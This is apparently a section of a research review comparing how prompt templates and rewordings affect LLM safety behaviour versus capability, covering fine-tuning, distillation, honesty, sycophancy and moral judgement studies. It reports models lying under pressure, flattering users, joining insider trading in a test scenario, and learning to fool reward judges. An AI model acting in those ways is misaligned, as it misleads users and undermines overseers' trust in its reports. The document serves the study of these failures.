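The two Alpaca templates give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the markers. Removing the markers lowered accuracy and raised unsafe compliance by 11.5 points each. On the log-odds scale, which partly adjusts for different starting rates, safety changed by 1.36 and accuracy by 0.95, a difference that could be due to chance. With the minimal templates, removing the markers lowered accuracy by 5 points and raised unsafe compliance by 9. In log-odds, safety changed by 1.55 and accuracy by 0.34, a difference too large to dismiss as chance.

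These results give the trigger explanation some support, but arithmetic depends on the template far more than that explanation implies. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from answers that the scoring program could not read, since Llama 2 learned to present answers to users inside its own template. The choice of safety test also matters. On AdvBench, whose requests are easier to recognise as harmful, unsafe compliance was at most 0.2% under all five templates, so accuracy was clearly more sensitive to the template than safety was.

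The safety prompt in the last row of the table is an instruction to behave safely, not a change of layout. It eliminated the most harmful replies, but accuracy fell by two thirds. Safety and accuracy can also move in opposite directions when the new template contains no safety prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the Alpaca wording cut unsafe compliance from 27.3% to 9.8% and accuracy from 71.1% to 60.7%.

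Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed the chat template from small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Unsafe compliance rose in all three, by 4 to 9 points on SORRY-Bench and by 6 to 23 points on HarmBench. Removing only part of the template sometimes had a larger effect than removing all of it, so an unfamiliar layout may be worse than none. The study does not report accuracy for the same layouts, so these rises could reflect either a specific weakness in safety or a model that works worse in general.

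### Do new skills depend on the template too?

Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on GSM8K under each template and tested each resulting model under all of them. This shows whether a capability learned late in training, in a single template, depends on that template as much as safety behaviour does.

Training with the Alpaca wording and chat markers raised arithmetic accuracy under that template from 20.6% to 33.1%. It also raised unsafe compliance from 4.8% to 46.4%, even though the training data contained only mathematics. The gain in accuracy and most of the damage to safety disappeared under the minimal chat template, where the same model scored 15.6%, lower than before training, and its unsafe compliance was 8.1%. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from learning to present answers in a particular form, but the result still suggests that narrow training can tie any behaviour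 to a template.

Other gains in accuracy carried over better. A model trained under the minimal chat template and tested with a safety prompt scored 30.0% on GSM8K and complied with 1.1% of harmful requests. A model trained and tested with the safety prompt scored 33.5% and complied with 18.1%. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment. This keeps most of the gain in accuracy and avoids most of the loss of safety, but the comparison between accuracy and safety is uneven because the prompt explicitly instructs the model to be safe.

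Adding safety examples to the training data also helped, but mainly with requests that resembled them. Under the minimal chat template, these examples cut unsafe compliance with direct requests from 11% to 0.25%. On 100 harmful requests that began like school mathematics problems, the rate fell only from 22% to 14%, still above the 4% measured before any fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues found the same limitation with poems.

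*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards more when that data resembles the data developers used for safety training. A shared template is one form of resemblance, which may be why training and testing with the same template weakened safeguards the most in the Llama 2 experiments.

### Distillation with and without the chat template

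Budathoki and colleagues studied the same problem in distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. They trained three students on harmless instructions, with or without the chat template, and tested all of them with it. The table shows percentages for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Utility measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

| Student | Training | Unsafe, HarmBench | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Utility |
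|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 12.2 | 26.7 | 19.8 |
| | Without template | 29.8 | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| | With template | 39.8 | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 11.6 | 16.0 | 22.4 |
| | Without template | 14.3 | 19.2 | 23.6 |
| | With template | 19.6 | 51.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | 17.7 | 36.3 | 22.5 |
| | Without template | 17.8 | 34.9 | 24.0 |
| | With template | 30.8 | 41.0 | 29.0 |

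Training with the template damaged safety more in all three students, and it also improved utility more, so both effects are larger when the training layout matches the test layout. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that safety is more sensitive than utility, but unsafe compliance and utility are measured in different units, so their changes can't be compared directly. The utility score is also a weak measure of capability, because it rises when a student picks up the style of the reference answers.

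The damage was greatest when both teacher and student used the template. Gemma's unsafe compliance on SORRY-Bench was then 51.4%, compared with 18.3% when only the student used the template. This could mean that mismatched templates protect safety, or that a student learns less of everything from a teacher that uses a different format. Utility scores for the mismatched pairs would distinguish these explanations, but the study does not report them.

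The students also changed internally. A model's refusal direction is the direction in its internal activity that best separates harmful from harmless requests. On a scale where 1 means identical, the students' estimated refusal direction had a similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99 after training without the template, and 0.53 to 0.75 after training with it. The loss of safety is therefore not limited to the opening words of the reply. Training with the template also changed the students' internal activity more overall, so the shift may not be specific to refusal.

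Training on a mixture of the two layouts allows changes in utility and unsafe compliance to be compared without depending on their units. When half of Gemma's training examples used the template, it got 91% of the extra utility that came from using the template in all of them, but only 61% of the extra unsafe compliance on SORRY-Bench. As that share increased, utility levelled off while unsafe compliance kept rising. The pattern was less regular for Llama, whose unsafe compliance on HarmBench was lower with an even mixture than with no template.

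## Honesty, sycophancy and moral judgement under rewording

A model can refuse a request whether or not it can carry it out, so refusal is fairly easy to separate from capability. Honesty is harder to separate, because a test that records only whether statements are true measures both knowledge, which is a capability, and honesty, which is a safety behaviour. If a model makes more false statements after rewording, such a test cannot show which of the two changed.

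### Separating what a model believes from what it says

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy using three quantities: the truth T, the model's belief B and its statement S. The model is accurate if B = T. It lies if S ≠ B and it intends someone to accept S as true. "Belief" here means the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a false one.

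Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK has a proposition with a known answer, neutral questions about it, and a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some pressure prompts require the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, supply invented statistics, or stand by an earlier false statement. The researchers ask a neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers.

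The table shows how MASK would score some invented replies about the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%.

| Neutral questions | Under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 11.4% | Accurate and honest |
| 15% each time | 15% | Inaccurate but honest |
| 11.4% each time | 5% | Accurate but lying |
| A different figure each time | 5% | No belief, so not a lie |

Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Leading models of early 2025 lied on 27% to 63% of the examples.

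The last row of the table creates a problem, because a model with unstable knowledge has fewer examples on which it can be scored as lying. If a model has a stable belief on a share c of the examples and lies on a share q of those, its honesty score is 1 − cq. Two models that each lie on half of the examples where they have a stable belief would score 70% and 55% if one had such beliefs on 60% of examples and the other on 90%. Larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently, so this scoring rule could explain part of the negative correlation between size and honesty.

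The same problem would affect a study that reworded the neutral questions. If the model's answers began to vary, its honesty score would rise even though it had not become more honest. Reporting lies as a share of the examples with a stable belief would avoid this.

MASK does not measure sensitivity to wording, because its pressure prompts add a motive that the neutral questions lack. Measuring that sensitivity would require keeping the pressure the same and changing only the wording.

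### A small test on 14 models

A small team tried something close to this in a five-day project in mid-2026. They took prompts from MASK, from a test of whether models attempt to persuade people, and from their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of answering independently. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typing errors to changes in tone and framing. The team ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times on 14 models.

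On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between variations of the prompt than between reruns of the original. Most models showed the same pattern on the other two tests, but less clearly. The changes had no consistent direction, and a variation that made one model more sycophantic could make another less so. More capable models did not reliably have steadier scores, and changes of tone and framing did not reliably affect scores more than typing errors did.

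The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy. The increase tended to be larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of this trend. Hypothetical framing also slightly changes the question, so the effect may not come from wording alone.

The project used only seven base prompts (two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy), which is too few to say how often rewording changes honesty in general. With four runs per variation, a model's score on a single honesty prompt could only move in steps of 0.25, and many scores started near 0 or 1, with little room to move in one direction. The team also compared 26 variations on three tests. About four of these 78 combinations would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the result for hypothetical framing needs a larger test.

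### Sycophancy responds to what the user reveals

Larger studies of sycophancy mostly vary what users reveal about themselves. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users wrote in the first person. "I think the treaty was signed in 1648" and "Was the treaty signed in 1648?" raise the same factual issue, but the user reveals which answer they expect only in the first. Different replies would be a failure of honesty if the model knows the date, but they would not show that the model is sensitive to arbitrary rewording.

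In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested whether the phrasing of such a cue matters as well as its content. They gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions, one neutral and seven with an added cue, such as confidence, distress, or a request for reassurance or independent judgement. The situations included unsupported claims, which the model could accept or reject, and forum posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong.

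They then replaced three of the cues with paraphrases and repeated part of the test. The table shows the change in sycophancy from the neutral version, in percentage points.

| Cue | Situation | Original cue | Average of two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | Unsupported claim | +22.4 | +19.8 |
| Asks for reassurance | Moral verdict | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Expresses distress | Unsupported claim | −0.8 | +1.4 |
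| Expresses distress | Moral verdict | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Asks for independent judgement | Unsupported claim | −19.6 | −18.2 |
| Asks for independent judgement | Moral verdict | −4.2 | −2.9 |

Asking for reassurance had a large effect, but paraphrasing the request changed that effect by less than 3 points. On average, then, the models responded much more to the request's meaning than to its wording, which is evidence against the idea that this behaviour depends on particular phrases. Individual items could still have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the averages.

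Huang and colleagues also report how often two randomly chosen versions of the same item receive different labels. The rate was 23.4% for Llama-3.2-3B on unsupported claims, 12.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on requests for advice and 11.8% for Qwen3-14B on moral verdicts. The equivalent rates for factual questions ranged from 2% to 23%. None of the three is clearly above that range, even though the versions include explicit requests for agreement and for independence. A model that always flattered the user would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that a model behaves well. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was sycophantic in 67% of its replies to neutral requests for advice.

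### Is knowledge the robust half?

According to the thin-layer view, knowledge is more stable under rewording than safety behaviour is, because pretraining presents each fact in many wordings. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* using probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones from a model's internal activity. They also asked the model whether a statement was true and measured the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

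They altered statements from four datasets by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranging the word order, negating them or translating them into French or Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_{i−1})),

where u_1 to u_N are the tokens of the statement and P is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing those before it. Text that resembles the training data usually has low perplexity.

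On simple statements in their original form, all the methods separated true from false almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, each with an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC fell as the statements became less familiar, across datasets and in most of the ten models. The researchers trained new probes on each altered version, so the fall means that truth became harder to read from the models' activity, rather than that an old probe failed on new text.

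The signal faded about as quickly for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so a correct answer to the original wording is poor evidence of a stable internal representation. Haller and colleagues did not check whether the model still answered these questions correctly after rewording when they selected them, so the result does not show that the signal fades while the answers stay correct.

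Topics that looked more familiar to the model were not reliably more stable, which weakens the claim that broad pretraining makes knowledge robust. Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the instability either, because translation damaged the signal without measurably raising perplexity.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary questions. Few people write with random punctuation, and a weaker signal may still be strong enough to produce the right answer. That would fit the accuracy studies, in which ordinary paraphrases usually changed average scores by only a few points. The study measured only a model's internal signal of truth, so it doesn't show whether the signal of harm would fade faster under the same changes.

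More direct evidence comes from models' answers. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write paraphrases that kept a question's meaning but caused wrong answers. They then tested other models on paraphrases of questions those models had answered correctly. The larger paraphrase generator gave these results for GPT-5.

| Questions | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
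|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the model used to train the generator, at least one of five paraphrases caused an error on 82% to 87% of questions. These tests resemble a search for jailbreaks more than a sample of ordinary phrasings, and they show that such a search can also find failures of knowledge. A fair comparison would be with results from jailbreak searches rather than with refusal rates under ordinary rewording.

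GPT-5's failures also tended to fall on the same items. If they had been independent, GPT-5 would have failed 41% of the SimpleQuestions items at least once (1 − 0.901⁵), but it failed 26%.

The figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Yu and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, and some of those answers would have been wrong if the original question had been asked again. DeepSeek-V3 also checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, both in training and in the evaluation, so the generator may have learned to produce paraphrases that pass the check despite changing the meaning.

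### Moral verdicts

Some moral judgements seem fairly stable under rewording. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models ten moral scenarios, each described in two ways. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, each tested with its reasoning mode on and off (for Gemini, at a higher and a lower setting). In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both descriptions for at least nine of the ten scenarios.

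In total, the models' verdicts stayed the same in 94 of 100 comparisons. The flip rate of 6% would be unremarkable for factual questions, and some of it may be noise, because up to 7 verdicts per model and mode varied between three runs of the same prompt across Madur's full set of 100 scenarios.

Ten pairs are too few to establish that a model is stable, because a model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still keep the same verdict on all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios, so testing mainly paraphrases of those easier scenarios would also make moral judgement look steadier than it is on disputed ones.

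Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. Their prompts describe a choice between helping a person or animal in little danger and saving an object that is about to be damaged. For example, a healthy dog is standing in a few centimetres of water, and an e-book reader has just fallen in beside it. There is no agreed right answer, but all four human raters chose the object every time, while the models often chose the person or animal.

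Another model rewrote the 285 prompts, and two judge models rejected any version that changed the meaning, leaving 262. The table shows how often four models chose the person or animal, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
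| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes is statistically reliable. For Jev, a model built to make structured choices, the interval is wide enough to include a fall of 22 points, so the test provides little evidence about its stability.

These are also mean shifts rather than flip rates, and individual choices were often unstable even without rewording. Over four runs of each original prompt, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each made both choices on 35% to 38% of the full set of prompts. That much noise would make a flip rate between the original and reworded prompts hard to interpret.

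The preference for protecting the living subject may not come from safety training. Li and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3.5 before and after post-training. The smaller model chose the person or animal 28% of the time before and 32% after, and the larger model 33% before and 37% after, but neither difference was reliable. Post-training changed the explanations more than the choices, making the models more likely to cite a general rule about putting living beings before property. If the preference comes mainly from pretraining, its stability under rewording is compatible with the thin-layer view, which predicts fragility only in what a model learns late.

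### When equivalent wordings are not equivalent

Researchers can mistake a flaw in their own paraphrases for a change in the model, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) illustrates. Aamir and Bin Adil studied whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They asked eight models of up to 14 billion parameters factual questions, then used one of four kinds of objection: a plain statement of doubt, an appeal to authority, an expression of distress or an appeal to what other people think. Each kind had five wordings meant to be equivalent.

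With the wording from the researchers' earlier study, models seemed to abandon their answer without giving another in 0.9% of cases. With three of the new wordings, the figure was 25% to 30%. Those wordings dropped an explicit request to reconsider, and the models often responded to the objection rather than the question. For instance, when a user said that the model's friends disagreed, models explained that they had no friends. In a second round of grading, 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model, were classified as replies of this sort. Without that second round, researchers could have reported a roughly thirtyfold effect of wording on sycophancy.

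Using one wording for each kind of objection is risky too. In the earlier study, Llama-3.2-1B appeared far more vulnerable to emotional objections than to plain ones, but this was due to the particular sentences used rather than to emotion. When Aamir and Bin Adil spread the test over five wordings, the difference disappeared. The model changed its answers to 30 questions only under the emotional objection and to 35 only under the plain one.

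The definition of failure can reverse a comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer more often after a plain objection than after an emotional one. When abandoned answers also counted as failures, the model failed more often after the emotional objection, though this difference could be due to chance.

Even at a temperature of zero, running the same model with less precise arithmetic changed the judge's verdict in 10% to 12% of the conversations, an effect as large as many reported effects of wording. Repeating a prompt on the same system would not reveal this variation, so a small difference may not appear on other hardware even if the repeated runs all agree.

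These conversations also show why knowledge and honesty are hard to separate when a model changes its answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) observes that most studies measure sycophancy with a single flip rate, which doesn't distinguish giving up a right answer from correcting a wrong one. After an objection, Qwen2.5-0.5B changed 17.9% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 3.6% of its wrong answers. The 14-billion-parameter version changed 15.1% of its right answers and corrected 22.9% of its wrong ones. The larger model gave up right answers only slightly less often but corrected wrong ones much more often, and a model can correct itself only if it can recall the right answer or work it out.

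### Failures centred on published test prompts

The standard prompt may be unusual. In a study published in January 2026, researchers wrote 200 variants of a well-known test scenario in which a model under pressure can take part in insider trading. The variants were meant to be equivalent, though they ranged from much shorter to much longer than the original, and the researchers ran each one 100 times on several models.

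Claude Sonnet 4 never took part, whatever the wording. Llama 3.3 took part in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but in only about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 took part in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with versions slightly shorter than the original. Some other models also failed most often when the prompt was close to the published wording and length. Testing only the published prompt would have made these models look much less safe than testing the variants.

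The researchers suggest that the scenario was in the models' training data and that the models learned to reproduce the misconduct it describes. That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. People who design such a scenario naturally keep a wording that produces the behaviour they want to study, so most rewordings will produce it less often. Much shorter versions may also leave out some of the pressure. The study tested only one scenario, so it cannot show how often published prompts have this effect.

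Training on known test prompts could also cause the opposite error, making a model's responses to the canonical prompts safer than its responses to their paraphrases. A model trained to refuse every request in a public benchmark might learn to recognise those requests without learning the general rule. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this, since none of their rewordings noticeably raised average unsafe compliance.

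Adding a few paraphrases to the training data may only enlarge the set of wordings a model recognises. Developers have to test the model on wordings, and preferably scenarios, that it has never seen to find out whether it has learned the rule. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of MASK's examples private for this reason. Varied training can still help. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their difficult paraphrases, and it then answered reworded factual questions more accurately.

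## Tests of safety and capability side by side

Seven studies measure safety and capability in the same models, which avoids some of the problems of comparing results from different papers. Their results disagree, partly because only two changed how a prompt presents a task, while the others changed the facts, the social pressure on the model, the computing conditions or the software around the model.

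### Group accuracy on safety and mathematics

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* reports the largest gap. The researchers wrote a group of variants for each task. GPT-5.2 handled 84% of the safety prompts and 97% of the mathematics prompts, but its group accuracy, which requires success on every variant in a group, was 18% on safety and 81% on mathematics. On moral reasoning, its average accuracy was 83% and its group accuracy was 29%.

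Most of the gap in group accuracy between safety and mathematics comes from the difference in average accuracy. The ratio ln G / ln A, where G is group accuracy and A is average accuracy, adjusts for this difference. The paper does not report the ratio, but its figures are enough to calculate it. For GPT-5.2, the ratio is 9.9 for safety and 7.8 for mathematics. If the safety ratio had also been 7.8, group accuracy on safety would have been 26% instead of 18%, still far below the 81% for mathematics.

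The table shows the ratio for all seven models that the researchers tested without further training. The in-distribution test resembles the data they used to train their own models. They made the out-of-distribution test with different models and procedures.

| Model | Safety, in-distribution | Mathematics, in-distribution | Safety, out-of-distribution | Mathematics, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
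| GPT-5.2 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.6 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | No group correct | 6.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No group correct | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

Of the five models with a safety ratio on the in-distribution test, three have a higher one and two have a lower one. On the out-of-distribution test, the safety ratio is higher for six of seven models, and the difference for GPT-5.2 is large.

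That second result is less reliable than it looks, because the ratio depends on the number of variants in a group, which the paper does not give. The reported percentages suggest that the safety groups were larger than the mathematics groups. On the out-of-distribution test, the average safety scores are all multiples of 1/408 and the group scores are multiples of 1/102, which would fit 102 groups of four. The mathematics scores are multiples of 1/226 and 1/113, which would fit 113 groups of two. Groups of two would tend to have a lower ratio than groups of four even if the models were equally sensitive to rewording in both subjects.

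GPT-5.2's safety scores also contradict each other. An average of 85.05% on 408 prompts means that it failed 61 prompts, but a group accuracy of 26.47% means that it failed 75 of the 102 groups. Since 61 failed prompts can make at most 61 groups fail, the two scores probably come from different sets of answers. The in-distribution groups seem to have about ten variants in both subjects, so their ratios are easier to compare, and those ratios show no consistent difference.

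The two sets of questions are also reworded in different ways. Many of the safety variants use common jailbreak templates, while the mathematics variants are ordinary questions in open, multiple-choice or true-or-false form. Even error-free scores would therefore show only that deliberate attacks on safety succeed more often than harmless changes of format cause wrong answers in mathematics. A closer match would surround the mathematics questions with text designed to mislead the model.

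### Training a model to treat variants alike

The same researchers developed a training method called anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), which is meant to make a model handle all variants of a task equally well. It builds on the fact that some variants give more reliable feedback than others. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but a judge model scores free-form replies, and the model being trained may learn to fool it.

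An older method, V-REx, penalises uneven performance. Let R_c be the risk under variant c, which is the average reward with its sign reversed. Training then minimises

mean of R_c + λ × variance of R_c,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The trouble is that the penalty shrinks just as much when the better variant gets worse. Suppose a model earns an average reward of 0.9 on a multiple-choice version and 0.5 on an open one. Lowering the first to 0.5 removes the penalty as completely as raising the second to 0.9. For two variants, the paper proves that once λ exceeds 1 divided by the gap (here 1/0.4 = 2.5), there is generally a change to the model that improves the total score while making the better variant worse.

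AIR uses the checkable variant as an anchor. It replaces the variance penalty with

Σ_c (R_c − τ)²,

where the sum covers only the open variants, and τ is the anchor's risk, treated as a constant during each training step. The gradient for each open variant is 2(R_c − τ)∇R_c, so the penalty has no direct incentive to make the anchor worse. If an open variant earns less than the anchor, the penalty pushes its reward up. If it earns more, which may mean that the model has fooled the judge, the penalty pushes its reward down.

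The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral and mathematics tasks, using a standard reinforcement learning method either alone or with one of the penalties. The table shows group accuracy as in-distribution / out-of-distribution percentages. The first row gives results for the publicly released instruct version.

| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
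| Released instruct version | 0.0 / 2.0 | 3.7 / 9.6 | 48.7 / 25.7 |
| Standard | 71.2 / 13.7 | 34.3 / 14.7 | 64.6 / 40.7 |
| Standard with V-REx | 35.4 / 8.8 | 7.2 / 3.7 | 60.7 / 42.5 |
| Standard with AIR | 84.6 / 60.8 | 59.9 / 47.8 | 63.7 / 61.1 |

Standard training produced a model that was fairly consistent on safety variants like those it had seen but very inconsistent on new ones. AIR closed much of that gap. With a second training algorithm, AIR again raised out-of-distribution group accuracy on safety, from 17% to 64%, but group accuracy on mathematics fell slightly, from 55% to 51%.

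The average scores suggest that standard training did not teach safety more superficially than mathematics. Compared with the released instruct version, standard training raised average accuracy on safety by 36 points in-distribution and 20 points out-of-distribution. In mathematics, the gains were 5 points and 0.4 points. Dependence on familiar variants was therefore not specific to safety, though the comparison is rough because the mathematics gain was small even in-distribution.

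The V-REx results suggest another reason safety behaviour might be fragile. V-REx did much more damage to safety and moral reasoning than to mathematics, where a program can check almost every answer. Safety training may therefore generalise poorly because its feedback is unreliable, rather than because it comes late. In an experiment that supports this idea, the researchers replaced the judge for open safety prompts with a crude rule that rewarded apologetic phrases. Under standard training, the model soon earned nearly the full reward, but it had not become safe according to a stricter judge. With AIR, the model also satisfied the rule, but it did much better with the stricter judge.

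AIR also brought the model's internal representations of each task's variants closer together. Their average distance from the centre of their group fell from 86.5 to 71.5. This measure is not adjusted for the overall size of the activations, so smaller activations could produce the same fall. The main results include no control test with harmless requests, so some of the improvement in safety could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

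### Changing the answer format

In an experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models safety and capability questions, each once with multiple-choice options and once without. Removing the options raised the score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by 4.8 points and the score on a sycophancy test by 19.6 points. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a capability test, by 9.2 points. The effect on capability was therefore larger than the effect on BBQ but smaller than the effect on sycophancy.

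These opposite effects make sense. The options in a knowledge test help a model that has only partly learned the answer, and let it guess when it hasn't learned it at all. In a test of bias or sycophancy, one of the options is the biased or flattering answer, so removing the options may make the model less likely to give that answer.

The two formats are also scored differently. A program extracts the chosen option from a multiple-choice answer, while a judge model reads an open-ended one. Gringras attributes the differences in results to the whole measurement procedure rather than to any change in the models' underlying safety. Elsewhere in the study, four of five exploratory findings changed, and some reversed, when Gringras detected refusals with keywords instead of a judge model.

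Averages also hid large differences between models. In another part of the study, software split each task into pieces and usually dropped the answer options. On the same sycophancy questions, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

### When the right answer changes

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, found that all 12 models they tested were more "brittle" on safety questions than on commonsense ones, by an average of 17.4 points. But they define brittleness as almost the opposite of sensitivity to wording.

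Each question in their study has a second version with an update that makes a different answer correct. For example, waiting for a human review is sensible when unusual activity on a file server matches a scheduled backup. It is harmful once a monitor shows that malicious software is encrypting the files. The brittle safety rate is

P(the model keeps its original answer after the update | the original answer was correct).

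The study measures rigidity, since a model that never changed its answer would have the worst possible brittle safety rate, 100%, even though its flip rate under rewording would be zero, the best possible.

On 351 safety questions, the models kept an answer that had become wrong 32.4% of the time. On 200 commonsense questions, 100 from each of two tests, they did so 15.1% of the time on average. The gap ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Qwen3-32B to 55.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the Llama model, the average gap was 13.9 points.

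Part of the gap may come from differences between the updates. Choi and Kwon required each commonsense update to support one new answer unambiguously, but allowed the safety updates to be ethically complex. They argue that this difference cannot explain the gap because it made the commonsense updates easier to follow. But easier updates would make models abandon their old answers more often on the commonsense questions, which is what they found.

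A smaller test handles this problem better. It uses 73 pairs of scenarios, each matching a safety scenario with a non-safety one that has the same template, number of options, answer positions and approximate length. Across four models, the models kept their old answer 11.9 percentage points more often in the safety scenarios (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 17.4). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B accounted for most of this difference. GPT-5.4 showed no statistically significant increase, and Qwen3-32B showed no increase. A language model screened the pairs, but no person checked them, and the stakes may have been higher in the safety scenarios.

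The models usually understood the update. Choi and Kwon asked three of them what the original action would now lead to. In 85% of the cases where the models had still chosen that action, they correctly predicted the harm. Some models may have kept their answer because they distrusted the update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether the update was true in 14 of the 21 failures analysed, compared with 2 of 73 for nine other models.

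How reliable the update seemed also made a large difference. Across seven models, the brittle safety rate averaged 25.0% with the standard prompt, 22.5% when the prompt described the update as verified and 44.4% when it described the update as unverified. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 17.2% to 78.1% with an unverified update. Caution can be reasonable in that case, because someone trying to manipulate a safety system might supply an unverified update. In a separate set of 24 scenarios, where the updates were mostly readings from monitors or sensors, all six models tested had rates under 5%.

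Rigidity and sensitivity to wording could have the same cause. A model that had learned to choose whatever looks cautious would keep choosing it after the facts changed, and might also change its choice if a rewording made another option look more cautious. Choi and Kwon tested only rigidity, so their result is compatible with the thin-layer view but does not show that rewording affects safety behaviours more than capabilities.

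### User pressure

Sycophancy tests can also compare safety with capability, since a user can press a model to change either a moral answer or a factual one. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. They then added a note saying that experts or most people preferred one option, but giving no evidence for that option.

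Kim and Flanigan measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under misleading pressure (harmful compliance) and how often it corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure (beneficial compliance). On factual questions under strong pressure, harmful compliance averaged 31.8% and beneficial compliance 40.2%. On moral questions, the rates were almost equal, at 37.1% and 36.8%. They conclude that models can distinguish helpful from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

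The results on the moral questions don't support that conclusion. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the test's moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would produce. If the labels are unrelated to a model's answers, the questions it gets "right" and "wrong" are the same kind of question, so we should expect the two rates to be equal whatever the model's moral judgement is like.

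Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed. Based on the number of cases in each group, the agreed answers matched the labels only about 51% of the time. When models agree with one another but still score at chance, there may be a fault in how the researchers turned the original test into two-option questions.

A comparison that ignores the labels is more informative. In all of these cases, the note opposed the model's first answer, so we can compare how often the model gave way. The combined published rates are about 34% for factual questions and 37% for moral ones, a small difference that varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini abandoned correct moral answers twice as often as correct factual ones (68% against 33%), while Llama-3.2-1B abandoned moral answers far less often than factual ones (12% against 68%). According to the text,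 harmful compliance was higher on moral questions in all nine models, but the published figures show this in only seven.

Prompts that changed compliance on moral questions tended to change it similarly on factual ones. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised harmful compliance from 37% to 51% on moral questions and from 32% to 47% on factual ones.

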